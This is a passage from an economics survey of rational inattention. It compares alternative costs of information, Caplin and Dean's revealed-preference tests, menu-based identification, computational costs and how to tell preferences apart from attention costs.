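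### Costs that make confidence expensive

The simplest fix is to make the penalty per bit rise as the agent uses more bits, for instance by raising mutual information to a power. Fitting this model to the experiment on stakes gives a power of 4.2. The agent then adds far fewer bits as stakes rise, but it uses them to draw the same distinctions as a Shannon agent with a suitable penalty per bit.

The posterior-separable class offers more freedom, because T can be any convex function. It determines how quickly each further gain in confidence becomes more expensive. Take two equally likely states, a reward c for naming the right one, and a cost of k times the expected rise in Σq². The best accuracy is

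1/2 + c/(4k),

up to a maximum of 1. Once c reaches 2k, this agent identifies the state with certainty. A Shannon agent never does, because its marginal cost grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The sharp categories that are inefficient under Shannon's measure can therefore be optimal under another one.

The laboratory data call for a cost that makes confidence harder to buy. Caplin and Dean use a family in which, with two states, the second derivative of T is

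k(q^(−ρ) + (1 − q)^(−ρ)),

where q is the posterior probability of one state. Shannon's cost has ρ = 1. The best fit to their data has ρ = 7, and reduces the mean squared error from 0.020 to 0.002. Dean and Neligh's experiment on stakes gives 13.4. At that value, the marginal cost of confidence rises more than 5,000 times as fast at 75% as at 50%, compared with a third faster under Shannon's measure. A cost this steep is nearly a ceiling on accuracy for the task.

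Under any uniformly posterior-separable cost, a moderate change in the prior doesn't change how confident the agent chooses to become, and an agent whose prior already exceeds that confidence processes no information. Dean and Neligh tested this prediction with 54 people, who judged whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, for $10. They first estimated each person's chosen confidence when the two states were equally likely, then raised the prior probability of one state to 60%, 75% and 85%.

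People whose confidence had been below the new prior should have stopped looking and always named the likelier state. Between 27% and 35% did, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have kept looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most people who should have stopped looking still sometimes named the less likely state. Among people who clearly should have kept looking, confidence changed significantly in only one of six comparisons.

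*Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) gives general tests for this class of costs and finds that it fits some experimental data and not others. Under these costs, an agent never needs more actions than there are states. *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence* (Bordoli and Iijima, 2025) checks this prediction in Dean and Neligh's data on three options and two states, and reports that a significant proportion of people used all three options. A few mistakes or a change of approach during the 75 rounds could also explain this, so it is weaker evidence than the effect of distance.

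Bloedel and colleagues propose another family of costs that, except in Shannon's case, are not posterior-separable. They keep much of the structure of mutual information but replace its logarithmic term with other convex functions, which allows a much wider range of responses to stakes. These costs also treat states with equal payoffs alike, so they can explain weak responses to incentives but not why it is hard to tell 49 from 51.

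### Costs that depend on distance

To explain the effect of distance, a cost must include some information about which states resemble each other. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford do this by assigning states to overlapping neighbourhoods. In the version that Dean and Neligh use, the cost is

K = Σ λᵢ P(Xᵢ) I(s; x | x in Xᵢ).

Here P(Xᵢ) is the prior probability of neighbourhood Xᵢ, and the last term is the mutual information between the signal s and the state x when the state lies in that neighbourhood. One neighbourhood contains every state, and each of the others contains two adjacent states.

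Suppose there are 48, 49, 51 or 52 red balls, all equally likely. Let a bit cost λ in the neighbourhood containing all four states and μ in each adjacent pair. A signal that reveals which colour is in the majority separates only one adjacent pair, 49 and 51, which has a prior probability of 1/2, so it costs λ + μ/2. A signal that groups 48 with 51 and 49 with 52 separates all three adjacent pairs and costs λ + 3μ/2. Both signals carry one bit, so they cost the same under Shannon's measure. With the neighbourhood cost, an agent prefers to merge adjacent states and distinguishes less sharply between states on either side of a group boundary.

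Dean and Neligh compared the models using the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

| Cost | Stakes | Distance | Both experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Neighbourhoods, raised to a power | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Neighbourhoods, with steeper entropy | 42 | 315 | 624 |

Adding only neighbourhoods explains the effect of distance but not the weak response to stakes, so a model of both experiments needs both changes. The combined models are still not a settled description of attention, because the best value of the steepness parameter ρ differs between experiments. It is 13.4 for the experiment on stakes and 1.05, almost exactly Shannon's value, for the one on distance. People also differ from one another. In the distance experiment, some kind of neighbourhood model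 best described 73% of participants, while Shannon's cost best described 17%.

Bloedel and colleagues propose a related cost in which the agent first learns which group contains the state and then learns about the states within that group. This cost can represent a state with several dimensions as harder to learn about than a state with one.

### A constant cost for each observation

In *The Cost of Information* (2023), Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz start from the cost of producing information. They require two independent signals together to cost the sum of what each costs alone, and a signal that arrives half the time to cost half as much as the same signal arriving every time. More informative signals must cost at least as much as less informative ones, and similar signals must have similar costs. The teacher's class survey fits these conditions, since questioning the twelfth student takes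 about as much effort as questioning the first.

Only one family of costs satisfies all of them:

C = Σ βᵢⱼ Σ P(s | i) ln [P(s | i) / P(s | j)].

In the log-likelihood-ratio cost, the first sum runs over ordered pairs of different states and the second over signals. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average strength of the evidence for state i over state j when i is true. The weight βᵢⱼ measures how hard it is to produce such evidence.

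When states are numbers, a natural choice is to make βᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(i − j)². The cost of a measurement with normal noise then depends only on its precision. In a 2019 version of their paper, Pomatto and colleagues apply this to a country's GDP per person, which could be any whole number from 20,000 to 80,000. Finding out whether it is even costs about 6,700 times as much as finding out equally accurately whether it is above 50,000. The two have essentially equal Shannon costs.

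They also compare the costs of repeated observations. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one. Under Shannon's measure, one toss costs 0.19λ, and infinitely many tosses, which reveal the favoured side with certainty, cost only 0.69λ. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, each toss adds the same amount, so certainty has an infinite cost.

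This cost changes the best level of detail in two ways. First, if nearby states are hard enough to distinguish, the probability of an action can change only gradually from one state to the next. By contrast, if the payoff jumps at 50, an agent with a Shannon cost changes its behaviour abruptly there and is equally accurate everywhere else.

Second, rare states receive less attention under the log-likelihood-ratio cost. As a disaster becomes less likely, the benefit of watching for it shrinks, but the cost of a given test stays the same. Shannon's cost shrinks along with the benefit, because a signal that is right 80% of the time carries fewer bits when one state is already likely. This is why the agent in the earlier example could still gain from watching for a 1% risk.

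The weights can also differ by direction, so confirming one state can have a higher information cost than confirming the other. Looking at the sky may reveal a black swan if one exists, but no equally easy test shows that all swans are white. If the two states are equally likely, Shannon's measure would assign the same cost to both tests.

Pomatto and colleagues present their cost as measuring something different from what Sims had in mind. In their example, Sims's theory describes the effort of reading a newspaper, and theirs describes the expense of producing it. For someone reading a printed GDP figure, the last digit is no harder to take in than the first. Counting balls falls between reading information and producing it. The information is already on the screen, but people can't design any signal they like. They can glance or count, and a glance is much less useful for 49 against 51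 than for 10 against 90. Compression may therefore fail in this task because the assumption that people choose their signals freely does not hold.

### Costs that favour a mixture

Requiring the costs of separate signals to add up exactly may be too strict. Bordoli and Iijima allow two different signals to cost less together than apart, though repeated copies of the same signal must still cost in proportion to their number. They also allow a random mixture of two information structures to cost less than the average cost of the two. Both assumptions make balanced information less costly than specialised information, much as it may be easier for a factory to produce some of each good than a large amount of one.

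Their costs are based on Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the simplest case the cost is proportional to

−ln Σ Π P(s | i)^(αᵢ),

where the sum runs over signals, the product runs over states, and the weights αᵢ add up to one. The full version evaluates a signal by several such measures, or weighted combinations of them, and charges the highest result. An agent with this kind of cost can have reason to learn a little about several distinctions where an agent with an additive cost for signals would concentrate on one. It may also use more actions than there are states, as some of Dean and Neligh's participants did.

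The table compares the costs of identifying which of two equally likely states is true, scaled so that 80% accuracy has a cost of 1. The quadratic cost is based on Σq², and the Rényi cost gives both states equal weight.

| Accuracy | Quadratic | Shannon | Log-likelihood ratio | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 99% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 3.6 | Infinite | Infinite |

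The four measures differ greatly near certainty but much less in the range where most participants were. Under any of them, the price of information would have to rise by a factor of 11 to 13 to explain the weak response in the experiment on stakes. Replacing Shannon's measure with one of the others while keeping the price constant therefore does not explain that response.

*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* questions what the cost should cover. It adds a cost for finding out which option has a useful characteristic, and this cost would remain whichever of these measures one used for the state.

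### Which predictions survive

Economists who keep using Shannon's cost can reply that much of the theory doesn't depend on it. Bloedel and colleagues note that no other cost yields such simple predictions, which is an advantage if the simpler model gets the direction of an effect right. Dean and Neligh describe a test by Ambuehl and co-authors in which people decided whether to take part in a transaction whose consequences they could investigate. Those who found information more costly responded more strongly to payments for taking part and decided with worse information. Shannon's cost predicts both results, as does a much broader class of costs.

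Several results about detail also hold under other cost measures. If more informative signals always cost more, the agent has no reason to distinguish two signals that lead to the same action. Higher stakes never make it less accurate at naming one of two equally likely states, and a new option can make an old one worth investigating. Under any posterior-separable cost, the agent can leave some options unconsidered and stop looking when its prior is strong enough, although the cut-off points depend on which cost is used.

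The exact logit rule no longer holds, and neither do the specific numbers derived from it, such as the share of disasters an agent misses. The result that one index can replace a hundred variables may also fail. It assumes that a noisy reading of their sum costs no more than a reading of one variable with the same number of bits, which may be false if the agent has to inspect each variable separately. Once the cost depends on the distance between states, the agent can no longer freely merge states just because they have the same payoffs.

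In some applications, the choice of cost measure determines whether a model predicts one possible outcome or several. Pomatto and colleagues point to work by Morris and Yang on situations where each person wants to act only if enough others do, such as a run on a bank. If people can change their behaviour abruptly at any threshold, as Shannon's cost allows, several outcomes are possible in the same circumstances, depending on what people expect of each other. If nearby states are hard to distinguish and behaviour must change gradually, only one outcome is possible.

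## Treating modelling effort as a cost in the objective

Economists disagree about how to measure the cost of attention, but nearly all of them subtract it from expected utility. The subtraction depends on four premises about the agent:

1. It has fixed values. Each action has a utility in each state, and that utility stays the same however the agent models the world.
2. Its modelling effort has a cost, which depends on the information structure and not on the payoffs at stake.
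3. The cost and the utility are in the same units.
4. The agent acts as if it chose its information structure and its actions to maximise expected utility minus the cost.

The first two premises amount to separation: one can state the agent's values without mentioning its model or its effort, and effort enters only as an additive cost. Let A be the set of available actions and π an information structure, and let B(A, π) be the expected utility of taking the best action in A after each signal. The agent then chooses π to maximise

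B(A, π) − K(π).

The cost K(π) does not depend on A. Reading a contract with a given degree of care takes the same effort whether $100 or $100,000 depends on it. Dean warns that this assumption is restrictive, and some plausible cost functions violate it.

The argument for a single objective of this kind is that an agent without one wastes effort. Suppose a lawyer reads a minor contract closely and skims a major one. If she skimmed the minor one and read the major one closely, she would spend the same total effort and probably prevent costlier mistakes. Caplin and Dean (2014) turn this argument into an exact test in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*.

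### What the cost stands for

Economists interpret the cost in at least three ways. The agent in the earlier example earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states is true, and its attention is priced at 0.5 per nat. It is right 88% of the time and its attention costs 0.16, so its net value is 0.72.

The cost may be effort that the agent feels. Caplin and Dean define it as disutility, which fits their experiments, in which participants make mistakes only because they are unwilling to concentrate harder for the money. On this reading the agent ends up with 0.72, because the effort is as real to it as the payoff.

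The cost may instead be the value of attention elsewhere, as it is for Sims. Looking uses capacity that would have yielded 0.16 in other tasks, but is not itself unpleasant. The agent gets 0.88 from this task and 0.16 less from the rest. The cost then depends on the payoffs of the other tasks, so it is independent of payoffs only while those tasks stay the same.

The cost K may also act as a constraint. If K is zero for every information structure the agent can manage and infinite for all others, maximising B − K is the same as maximising B over the structures the agent can manage. The agent then keeps the full 0.88, because K is zero for the structure it chooses.

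The readings can imply the same guesses but different conclusions about what would help the agent. Suppose someone offers to guess for it with the same 88% accuracy. An agent that dislikes effort would pay up to 0.16 for this. An agent with other uses for its attention would pay the same, but only while it has those uses. An agent with a fixed attention limit for this one task would pay nothing.

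### An exchange rate between payoffs and effort

Utility has no natural unit. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every utility a hundred times larger and turns an attention price λ of 0.5 dollars per nat into 50 cents per nat. The agent behaves exactly as before, because its choices depend only on the ratio of utility to λ. Raising the stakes can change its behaviour, because payoffs rise while λ stays the same.

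De Oliveira, Denti and colleagues (2017), in *Rationally inattentive preferences and hidden information costs*, prove a general version of this point that doesn't assume Shannon's measure. If two descriptions fit the same agent, and both use cost functions that meet some standard conditions, then they differ only by a common factor that multiplies all utilities and costs, and perhaps a constant added to the utilities.

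λ is an exchange rate between payoff and information, so a value such as 0.5 is meaningful only when the units of payoff are specified. To compare how costly attention is for two people, we must first put their payoffs on a common scale. Money is one such scale, though a dollar may not be worth the same to both people.

### Two conditions on choices

Nobody can observe K directly, so Caplin and Dean ask which choices are consistent with some additive cost. Their observer knows the agent's prior and utilities and sees, across several decision problems, how often the agent takes each action in each state.

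The observer doesn't see the agent's signals, but can treat each action as a signal. This recovers the agent's true information structure if the agent takes each action after only one signal, and otherwise gives a garbling of it. The test requires only that the true structure be worth at least as much as the garbled one in every problem, which follows from Blackwell's theorem, and exactly as much in the problem where the agent used it.

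The first condition is no improving action switches. For every action y that the agent takes, and every other available action z,

Σ g(x) P(y | x) [U(y, x) − U(z, x)] ≥ 0,

where g(x) is the prior probability of state x. In words, the agent could not do better by taking z on all the occasions when it takes y.

Dean gives an example of choices that no cost of attention can explain. A screen shows 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability. Action a pays 20 if there are 49, and action b pays 10 if there are 51. Someone chooses a half the time when there are 49 red balls and a third of the time when there are 51. When this person chooses b, the probability of 49 red balls is 3/7, so a would earn 8.6 on average, while b earns 5.7. Always choosing a would earn 10 on average, compared with 8.3 for the person's actual choices, and would require no attention.

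The other condition, no improving attention cycles, compares decision problems. Let the agent use the structure π₁ in problem A₁, π₂ in A₂, and so on up to πₙ in Aₙ. Then for any such list of problems,

B(A₁, π₁) + B(A₂, π₂) + … + B(Aₙ, πₙ) ≥ B(A₁, π₂) + B(A₂, π₃) + … + B(Aₙ, π₁).

The right-hand side is what the agent would earn if it used each problem's information structure in the problem before it on the list. Its total cost would be the same under any additive cost function, because it would still use the same structures. If the total payoff rises, the agent was using its information structures in the wrong problems.

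Dean's example of a failure has two problems with the same two equally likely states. A correct choice is worth 10 in one problem and 20 in the other. The agent chooses correctly 3/4 of the time when the reward is 10, but only 2/3 of the time when it is 20.

| Payoff for a correct choice | Expected payoff at accuracy 3/4 | Expected payoff at accuracy 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 1/2 | 6 2/3 |
| 20 | 15 | 13 1/3 |

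When the stakes are 10, the agent chooses the higher accuracy and gains 5/6, so the extra accuracy can cost at most 5/6. When the stakes are 20, it forgoes a gain of 5/3 by choosing the lower accuracy, so the same extra accuracy must cost at least 5/3. No cost satisfies both conditions. Swapping the two accuracies would raise the total payoff from 20 5/6 to 21 2/3 for the same effort, and any cost difference from 5/6 to 5/3 would then explain the agent's choices.

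Caplin and Dean prove that an agent's choices fit some additive cost if and only if they meet both conditions. The cycle condition is necessary because an agent that maximises B − K must weakly prefer the structure it chose in each problem to the next structure on the list, and adding these inequalities cancels every cost, since each appears once on both sides.

The converse requires constructing a cost function. Any problem can be the starting point, and its information structure costs zero. The cost of any other structure πⱼ is the largest total over all chains of problems from the starting point to Aⱼ, where each step adds what a problem would gain from using the next problem's structure instead of its own. The maximum exists because, under the cycle condition, going round a cycle never increases the total. Structures the agent never used have infinite cost. Economists use the same method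 to find taxes that lead people to choose a particular set of actions.

The theorem also covers an agent that learns in stages and decides after each one whether to continue, with costs that add up over time. Caplin and Dean show that this agent's choices must meet the same two conditions and no others.

### Is the theory empty?

An unobservable cost cannot explain every behaviour. An economist can say that someone ignored useful information because the cost of using it was too high, but no cost function fits the failing cases.

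The sceptic is right about single decisions, though, because with only one decision problem the cycle condition compares the agent's structure with itself and rules nothing out. Any choices without an improving switch fit a cost function that assigns zero cost to the agent's own structure and infinite cost to all others. The theory gets its empirical content from keeping the same cost function across problems. Explaining the example above by supposing that the agent was tired in the second problem would give up that content, because it would let the cost function change between problems.

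A single exchange rate across problems is also a substantive assumption. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that the cycle condition is a special case of a weaker test from the theory of consumer choice, which allows the weight on payoffs relative to effort to vary between problems. The agent in the table passes the weaker test if payoffs count at least twice as heavily in the first problem as in the second. Someone who cared about winning a prize but not about its size would weight payoffs this way. The weaker test still rejects an agent if, in each of two problems, it uses the structure that would have earned more in the other.

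Some common assumptions about costs can't be tested by observing choices. Caplin and Dean prove that if choices fit any additive cost, they also fit one under which ignoring everything is free, more informative structures never cost less, and choosing between two information structures at random costs no more than their average. For example, suppose an agent uses a finer structure in one problem and a coarser one in another. The finer structure would have earned at least as much in the second problem, so the agent would have used it there too if it were cheaper. An agent might find it harder to ignore a conversation than to follow it, but choices of this kind couldn't reveal that.

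Caplin and Dean ran three experiments with screens of red and blue balls. In one, where people had to tell 49 red balls from 51, average accuracy rose from 62% for a $2 prize to 77% for a $30 prize. With two equally likely states and equal prizes, the cycle condition requires only that accuracy never falls as the prize rises. The slow rise in accuracy is therefore evidence against a constant cost per bit, but not against subtracting some cost. Only one participant significantly violated the switch condition, and 83% showed no significant violation of the cycle condition.

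Another experiment tested whether people direct their attention to the more rewarding distinctions. There were 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and the 24 participants chose between one action that paid for 29 or 69 and another that paid for 31 or 71. The experimenters varied how much was at stake in telling 29 from 31 and in telling 69 from 71.

| Pair to tell apart | Stake in the other pair | Accuracy for $1 | Accuracy for $10 |
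|---|---|---|---|
| 29 and 31 | $1 | 67% | 77% |
| 29 and 31 | $10 | 64% | 75% |
| 69 and 71 | $1 | 63% | 68% |
| 69 and 71 | $10 | 66% | 69% |

All four changes go in the direction that the cycle condition requires, but only the two for 29 and 31 are statistically significant.

Across the three experiments, 75% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. However, each person faced each problem only 50 times, which is too few to detect small violations. Caplin and Dean therefore also calculated how much money the violations cost people. The losses were small, and much smaller than those of simulated participants who chose at random.

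The tests support the view that the agent subtracts something for attention, but they do not identify what it subtracts. Felt effort, the value of using attention elsewhere, and a fixed limit on attention can each produce choices that meet both conditions.

### Choosing between menus

De Oliveira and colleagues test the same claim with different evidence. Their agent chooses a menu today, meaning a set of options, and picks one option from it tomorrow after paying as much attention as it likes. The menu's value is

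V(A) = max [B(A, π) − K(π)],

with the maximum over all information structures. An agent that finds attention costly will pay more for menus that are easy to choose from.

They prove that preferences between menus have this form if and only if they satisfy seven axioms. Three are technical: the agent can rank all menus consistently, its ranking has no sudden jumps, and payoffs have no upper or lower limit that would interfere with the proof. The others describe the agent's attitude to attention:

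- Adding an option never makes a menu worse, because the agent can ignore it.
- Adding an option that is no better in any state than one already on the menu never makes it better.
- If two menus are equally good, the agent likes either at least as much as having to plan a choice from both before a coin toss decides which choice counts.
- If a coin toss will decide between a menu and a single fixed option, replacing that option with another doesn't change how the agent ranks the menus it might be combined with.

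The first of these is open to doubt. Dean links it to research on having too much choice. A diner who would pay for a shorter menu violates it, and no additive cost of this kind can explain that preference.

The axiom about coin tosses can distinguish a cost from a fixed limit. Suppose a menu offers the two guesses from the earlier example, and the agent values it at 0.72. The agent must now guess before a coin toss decides whether it gets the payoff from its guess or a sure 0.72. Because its effort will be wasted half the time, it attends less closely, is right only 73% of the time, and values the arrangement at 0.67. An agent with a fixed limit of 0.33 nats values the menu at 0.88, and is just as happy with a coin toss between the menu and a sure 0.88, because attention within its limit costs it nothing. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that the seven axioms plus this indifference describe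 exactly the agents whose cost is equivalent to a fixed limit.

Menu choices can also reveal more about the cost than choices made after looking. If ignoring everything is free, more informative structures never cost less, and random mixtures cost no more than the average of their parts, then there is only one possible cost function for a given scale of utility:

K(π) = sup [B(A, π) − V(A)],

where the supremum, or least upper bound, is over all menus. For any one menu, the difference between what π would earn and what the agent will pay for the menu is a lower limit on the cost of π. Suppose an economist wants to know what it would cost the agent in the example to identify the state with certainty.

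| Payoff for a correct guess | What the agent will pay for the menu | Lower limit on the cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 9.65 | 0.35 |

The limits approach 0.35, this agent's true cost of one full bit. In practice, the economist would need reliable answers about many menus, some with very high stakes. The method also depends on people correctly predicting how much effort they will make tomorrow.

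Ellis's *Foundations for optimal inattention* gives a similar result for agents that sort states into sharp categories. It sets out axioms under which an agent chooses a partition of the states to maximise expected utility minus the partition's cost. The key axiom is that removing an option the agent never chooses leaves its other choices unchanged.

### Computation inside the utility function

Information costs leave out the effort of working out what follows from what one already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage described this problem in 1967, in a passage quoted in Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). Someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so this person has to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Under Shannon's measure, learning the digit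 takes zero bits, because it follows from the definition of π and a consistent prior already gives it a probability of 1.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, deal with this by making computation one of the things the agent has preferences about. The agent doesn't choose an action directly. It chooses a program M, which takes an input t and produces an action. The program has a complexity C, which might be its running time, the memory it uses or the difficulty of discovering it. The agent chooses the program with the highest value of

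Σ P(x, t) u(x, t, M(x, t), C(M, x, t)),

where the sum runs over states x and inputs t. Complexity is one of the arguments of the utility function u, so it can affect utility in any way. Subtracting it is the simplest special case, and the one that Halpern and Pass mostly use in their examples.

In one example, someone wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, or receives $1 for passing. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass unless the number is easy. To represent someone who can't tell whether a number is prime, they allow logically impossible states, such as one where a prime number is not prime. They also represent uncertainty about a program's running time by letting it differ between states.

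However, the cost of computing does not quite explain why people would pass. In the formal version, the numbers are below 2⁴⁰ and fewer than 4% are prime, so answering "not prime" without any computation would earn about $925 on average. Someone who passes must be very averse to losing $1,000, or must suspect that the number was chosen so that it was almost as likely to be prime as not.

Even a small cost of reading evidence can make an agent's conclusion depend on its starting belief and the evidence it reads first. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each piece of evidence about it is right 80% of the time. A correct conclusion is worth 1, and each piece costs 0.03 to read. An agent that decides in advance how many pieces to read does best with three, which give 90% accuracy and a net value of 0.81, compared with 0.79 for five. It ignores all later evidence, however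 much there is. Two people who instead stop once they feel confident enough can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence if their starting beliefs differ slightly.

Accounting for computation in the objective also gives value to information that would otherwise be worthless. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so its value by the usual definition is zero. But it raises the chance of opening the safe from about one in a million to certainty for someone with time to try only 2²⁰ combinations.

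The framework is more general than subtracting an information cost, but this makes it harder to test. Almost any behaviour fits some complexity function and some utility function, so predictions depend on what the economist assumes about both. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) also acknowledges that an agent could not maximise expected utility without knowing how complex each program is on each input. The agent can use probabilities instead, but *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that calculating them may also take a lot of computation.

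### Who pays for choosing the model?

This difficulty affects every theory that subtracts a cost of effort. Choosing the best information structure is usually harder than choosing an action. Dean's seller has only three prices but infinitely many information structures to compare, and finding the best one takes many rounds of calculation. It seems odd to assume that a seller whose limited attention prevents it from choosing the best price can solve this harder problem perfectly and without effort. The theory could subtract a cost for that effort too, but then the seller has to decide how much effort to spend on choosing an information structure, which is another problem with its own cost, and so on without end.

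Sometimes the later steps hardly matter. The agent guessing between two states loses only about 0.013 if it settles for 80% accuracy when 88% would be best, so improving its choice is worth at most that much. This applies only to an agent already close to the best plan. An agent that has wrongly stopped watching for a disaster may lose far more.

Lipman offers a more general answer, in which an agent has limited rationality because it doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose one action pays $100 and another pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the rule and still be unsure what the second action pays. Lipman treats this as uncertainty about the state, again allowing logically impossible states.

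Lipman then builds up the agent's options in levels. The lowest level contains only the actions. The second adds every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them, such as testing the number on a calculator and then choosing. The agent may be unsure how well these procedures work or how long they take, so he adds states to represent that uncertainty too. The third level adds procedures for reducing this new uncertainty, such as buying a book of algorithms. Adding a level never changes how the agent sees the options it already had.

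The regress would end at a level that already contained every procedure for reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options at that level. Going through all the finite levels is generally not enough to reach one. For example, an agent could think about the problem by using a computation from the first level, then one from the second, then one from the third, and so on. This procedure belongs to no finite level.

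Lipman therefore uses the infinite numbers of set theory to continue the sequence beyond the finite levels. A single procedure can produce only so many different histories of computation, which limits how many levels it can draw from. If the sequence is long enough, no procedure's levels can reach all the way up it, so every procedure already appears below the top and there is nothing more to add. The proof requires a limit on how many levels a single computation can use, but this limit can be infinite.

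Lipman argues that once the agent's options include every way of thinking about its options, we can only assume that it chooses the option that seems best to it. The infinite sequence is part of the economist's effort to describe the agent's situation completely, and the agent does not have to work through it.

Lipman's argument removes the apparent contradiction in assuming that an agent with limited rationality chooses optimally, but it doesn't justify everything rational inattention assumes. Lipman's agent does what looks best to it and may be badly wrong. Rational inattention assumes the agent knows the true cost of every information structure and correctly works out what each one is worth. Lipman proves that a complete description exists but doesn't show how to find it, and he takes the agent's perceptions as given. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty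 about that procedure.

What an agent perceives may depend on details that rational inattention leaves out. Lipman imagines an agent with a list of 45,000 strategies, in which the second is always better than the first. The agent will probably notice this and avoid the first strategy. If the better one were 20,000th on the list, the agent might never compare the two. In the standard theory, the order of a list has no effect on behaviour unless the economist includes it in the cost.

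### Repeated and one-off decisions

Most economists who use rational inattention have a simpler answer to the regress. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe rational inattention as an as-if model, in which the agent chooses as if it had solved the whole problem, however it arrived at its choices. It may have once worked out a good way to direct its attention and reused it many times, learned one gradually from experience, or inherited one through evolution. In their example, a personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which parts to look at without reconsidering this for each applicant.

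A plan that takes a lot of effort to find can still be worth finding if the agent uses it enough times. In the two-state example, the best plan is worth 0.22 more per decision than guessing blindly. If finding it takes effort worth 20, the gains outweigh the effort after 93 decisions, so an agent that makes the decision only once should not look for it.

An agent can learn by trial and error only if it finds out how its choices turned out and conditions stay stable long enough for the lessons to remain useful. A personnel manager learns how the people she hired perform but seldom hears about those she rejected, so she may keep reading the wrong parts of a CV for years.

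The as-if reply therefore doesn't cover decisions that are new to the agent and won't recur. Some leave no time to think, such as the driver's reaction when the car in front bursts a tyre. People have plenty of time to choose a career or a pension plan, but they do so only a few times and get little practice. They often discover that they attended to the wrong things when it is too late to use the lesson. Savage's bet on a digit of π is also a one-off decision. In such cases an agent may still weigh effort against payoff, but there is little reason to expect it to find the best balance.

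The experimental support comes almost entirely from the favourable cases. Caplin and Dean's participants each answered 200 questions, because an observer needs many repetitions to estimate how often someone takes each action in each state. For a one-off decision, an experimenter could instead test preferences between menus beforehand by asking people what they would pay to have certain options available. But their answers would reflect how well they expect to direct their attention, and they might be wrong about that too.

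## Telling values apart from attention costs in observed choices

Caplin and Dean set the prizes, so they knew what each choice was worth to their participants. Most observers see only what people choose, and have to infer both what those people want and what took too much attention to notice.

Caplin's *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016) traces this problem to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak. Someone who switches between two options may have trouble seeing how they differ, or may see the difference and like them about equally. Block and Marschak called these two causes perceptibility and desirability. Clearer labels would change choices in the first case but have little effect in the second.

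In the logit rule, the two causes take the same form. The rule multiplies e^(U/λ) by the weight P(y), which depends on the prior, and

P(y) e^(U/λ) = e^([U + λ ln P(y)]/λ).

The weight P(y) therefore affects choices in the same way as adding λ ln P(y) to the utility of option y. Take the agent that guesses between two states, with an attention price of 0.5 per nat and a prior of 0.7 on the first state. Its weights are 0.76 and 0.24. An observer who took it for an ordinary logit chooser would mistake its higher expectation of the first state for a preference for naming that state, worth 0.58 when a correct guess is worth 1. For an option the agent never considers, the extra utility is minus infinity, so the observer can't tell whether the agent ignored the option or intensely disliked it.

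We also can't infer λ, the attention cost per bit, from choices alone, because choices depend only on the ratio of payoffs to λ. If an agent is right 88% of the time, its payoffs and λ may both be large or both be small.

### Inattention that looks like random tastes

Economists usually explain variation in choices with an additive random-utility model. Each option i is worth vᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random amount that the agent knows and the observer doesn't, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Different distributions of ε give the logit and related models.

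Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that inattention can reproduce any such model. Let W(v) be the expected value of the best option. Its slope in vᵢ is the probability that the agent chooses i. Now define

W*(q) = max [q·v − W(v)],

with the maximum over all v. For the logit, −W* is Shannon's entropy, and for other models it is a generalised entropy. Charge an inattentive agent for the expected fall in this entropy, with payoffs scaled so that the price is 1. In each state it then chooses its action probabilities p to maximise

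p·(u + w) − W*(p),

where u lists the payoffs in that state and w is a list of constants that depends on how often the agent takes each action overall. The solution is the choice probabilities of the random-utility model with utilities u + w. The published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), states the result for one given prior, which the constants in w summarise.

In one of their examples, five options are equally likely to be the best, and they are split into a group of three and a group of two. Under a cost that lets learning about one option spill over to others in its group, the agent picks each option in the larger group 22% of the time and each in the smaller group 17% of the time. An observer might conclude that the agent prefers the options in the larger group, but the gap comes entirely from the cost of attention. This cost depends on how the options are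 grouped as well as on what the agent learns about the state. The requirement in the previous section that the cost depend only on the information structure would therefore rule it out.

### What breaks the tie

How often people choose an option overall shows little about what they know. Two people may each choose it half the time, one mostly when it is better and the other regardless of whether it is. To tell them apart, an observer has to record choices in each state, as psychologists have done since Ernst Weber's work in 1834. But the equivalence with random utility also holds for choices within each state, so separating values from attention costs requires changing something else as well.

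One way to tell values apart from attention costs is to change the prior while keeping payoffs fixed. When the two states are equally likely, the guessing agent is right 88% of the time in the second state. When that state's probability falls to 0.3, the agent is right only 70% of the time there. A random-utility agent that saw the state would behave the same in both cases. A random-utility agent that received a fixed noisy signal might also respond to the prior, so such a response can't show that the agent chooses its attention.

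Changing the menu can. Dean gives an example with 49 or 51 red balls on a screen.

| Option | Payoff with 49 red | Payoff with 51 red |
|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 23 |
| b | 20 | 25 |
| c | 40 | 0 |

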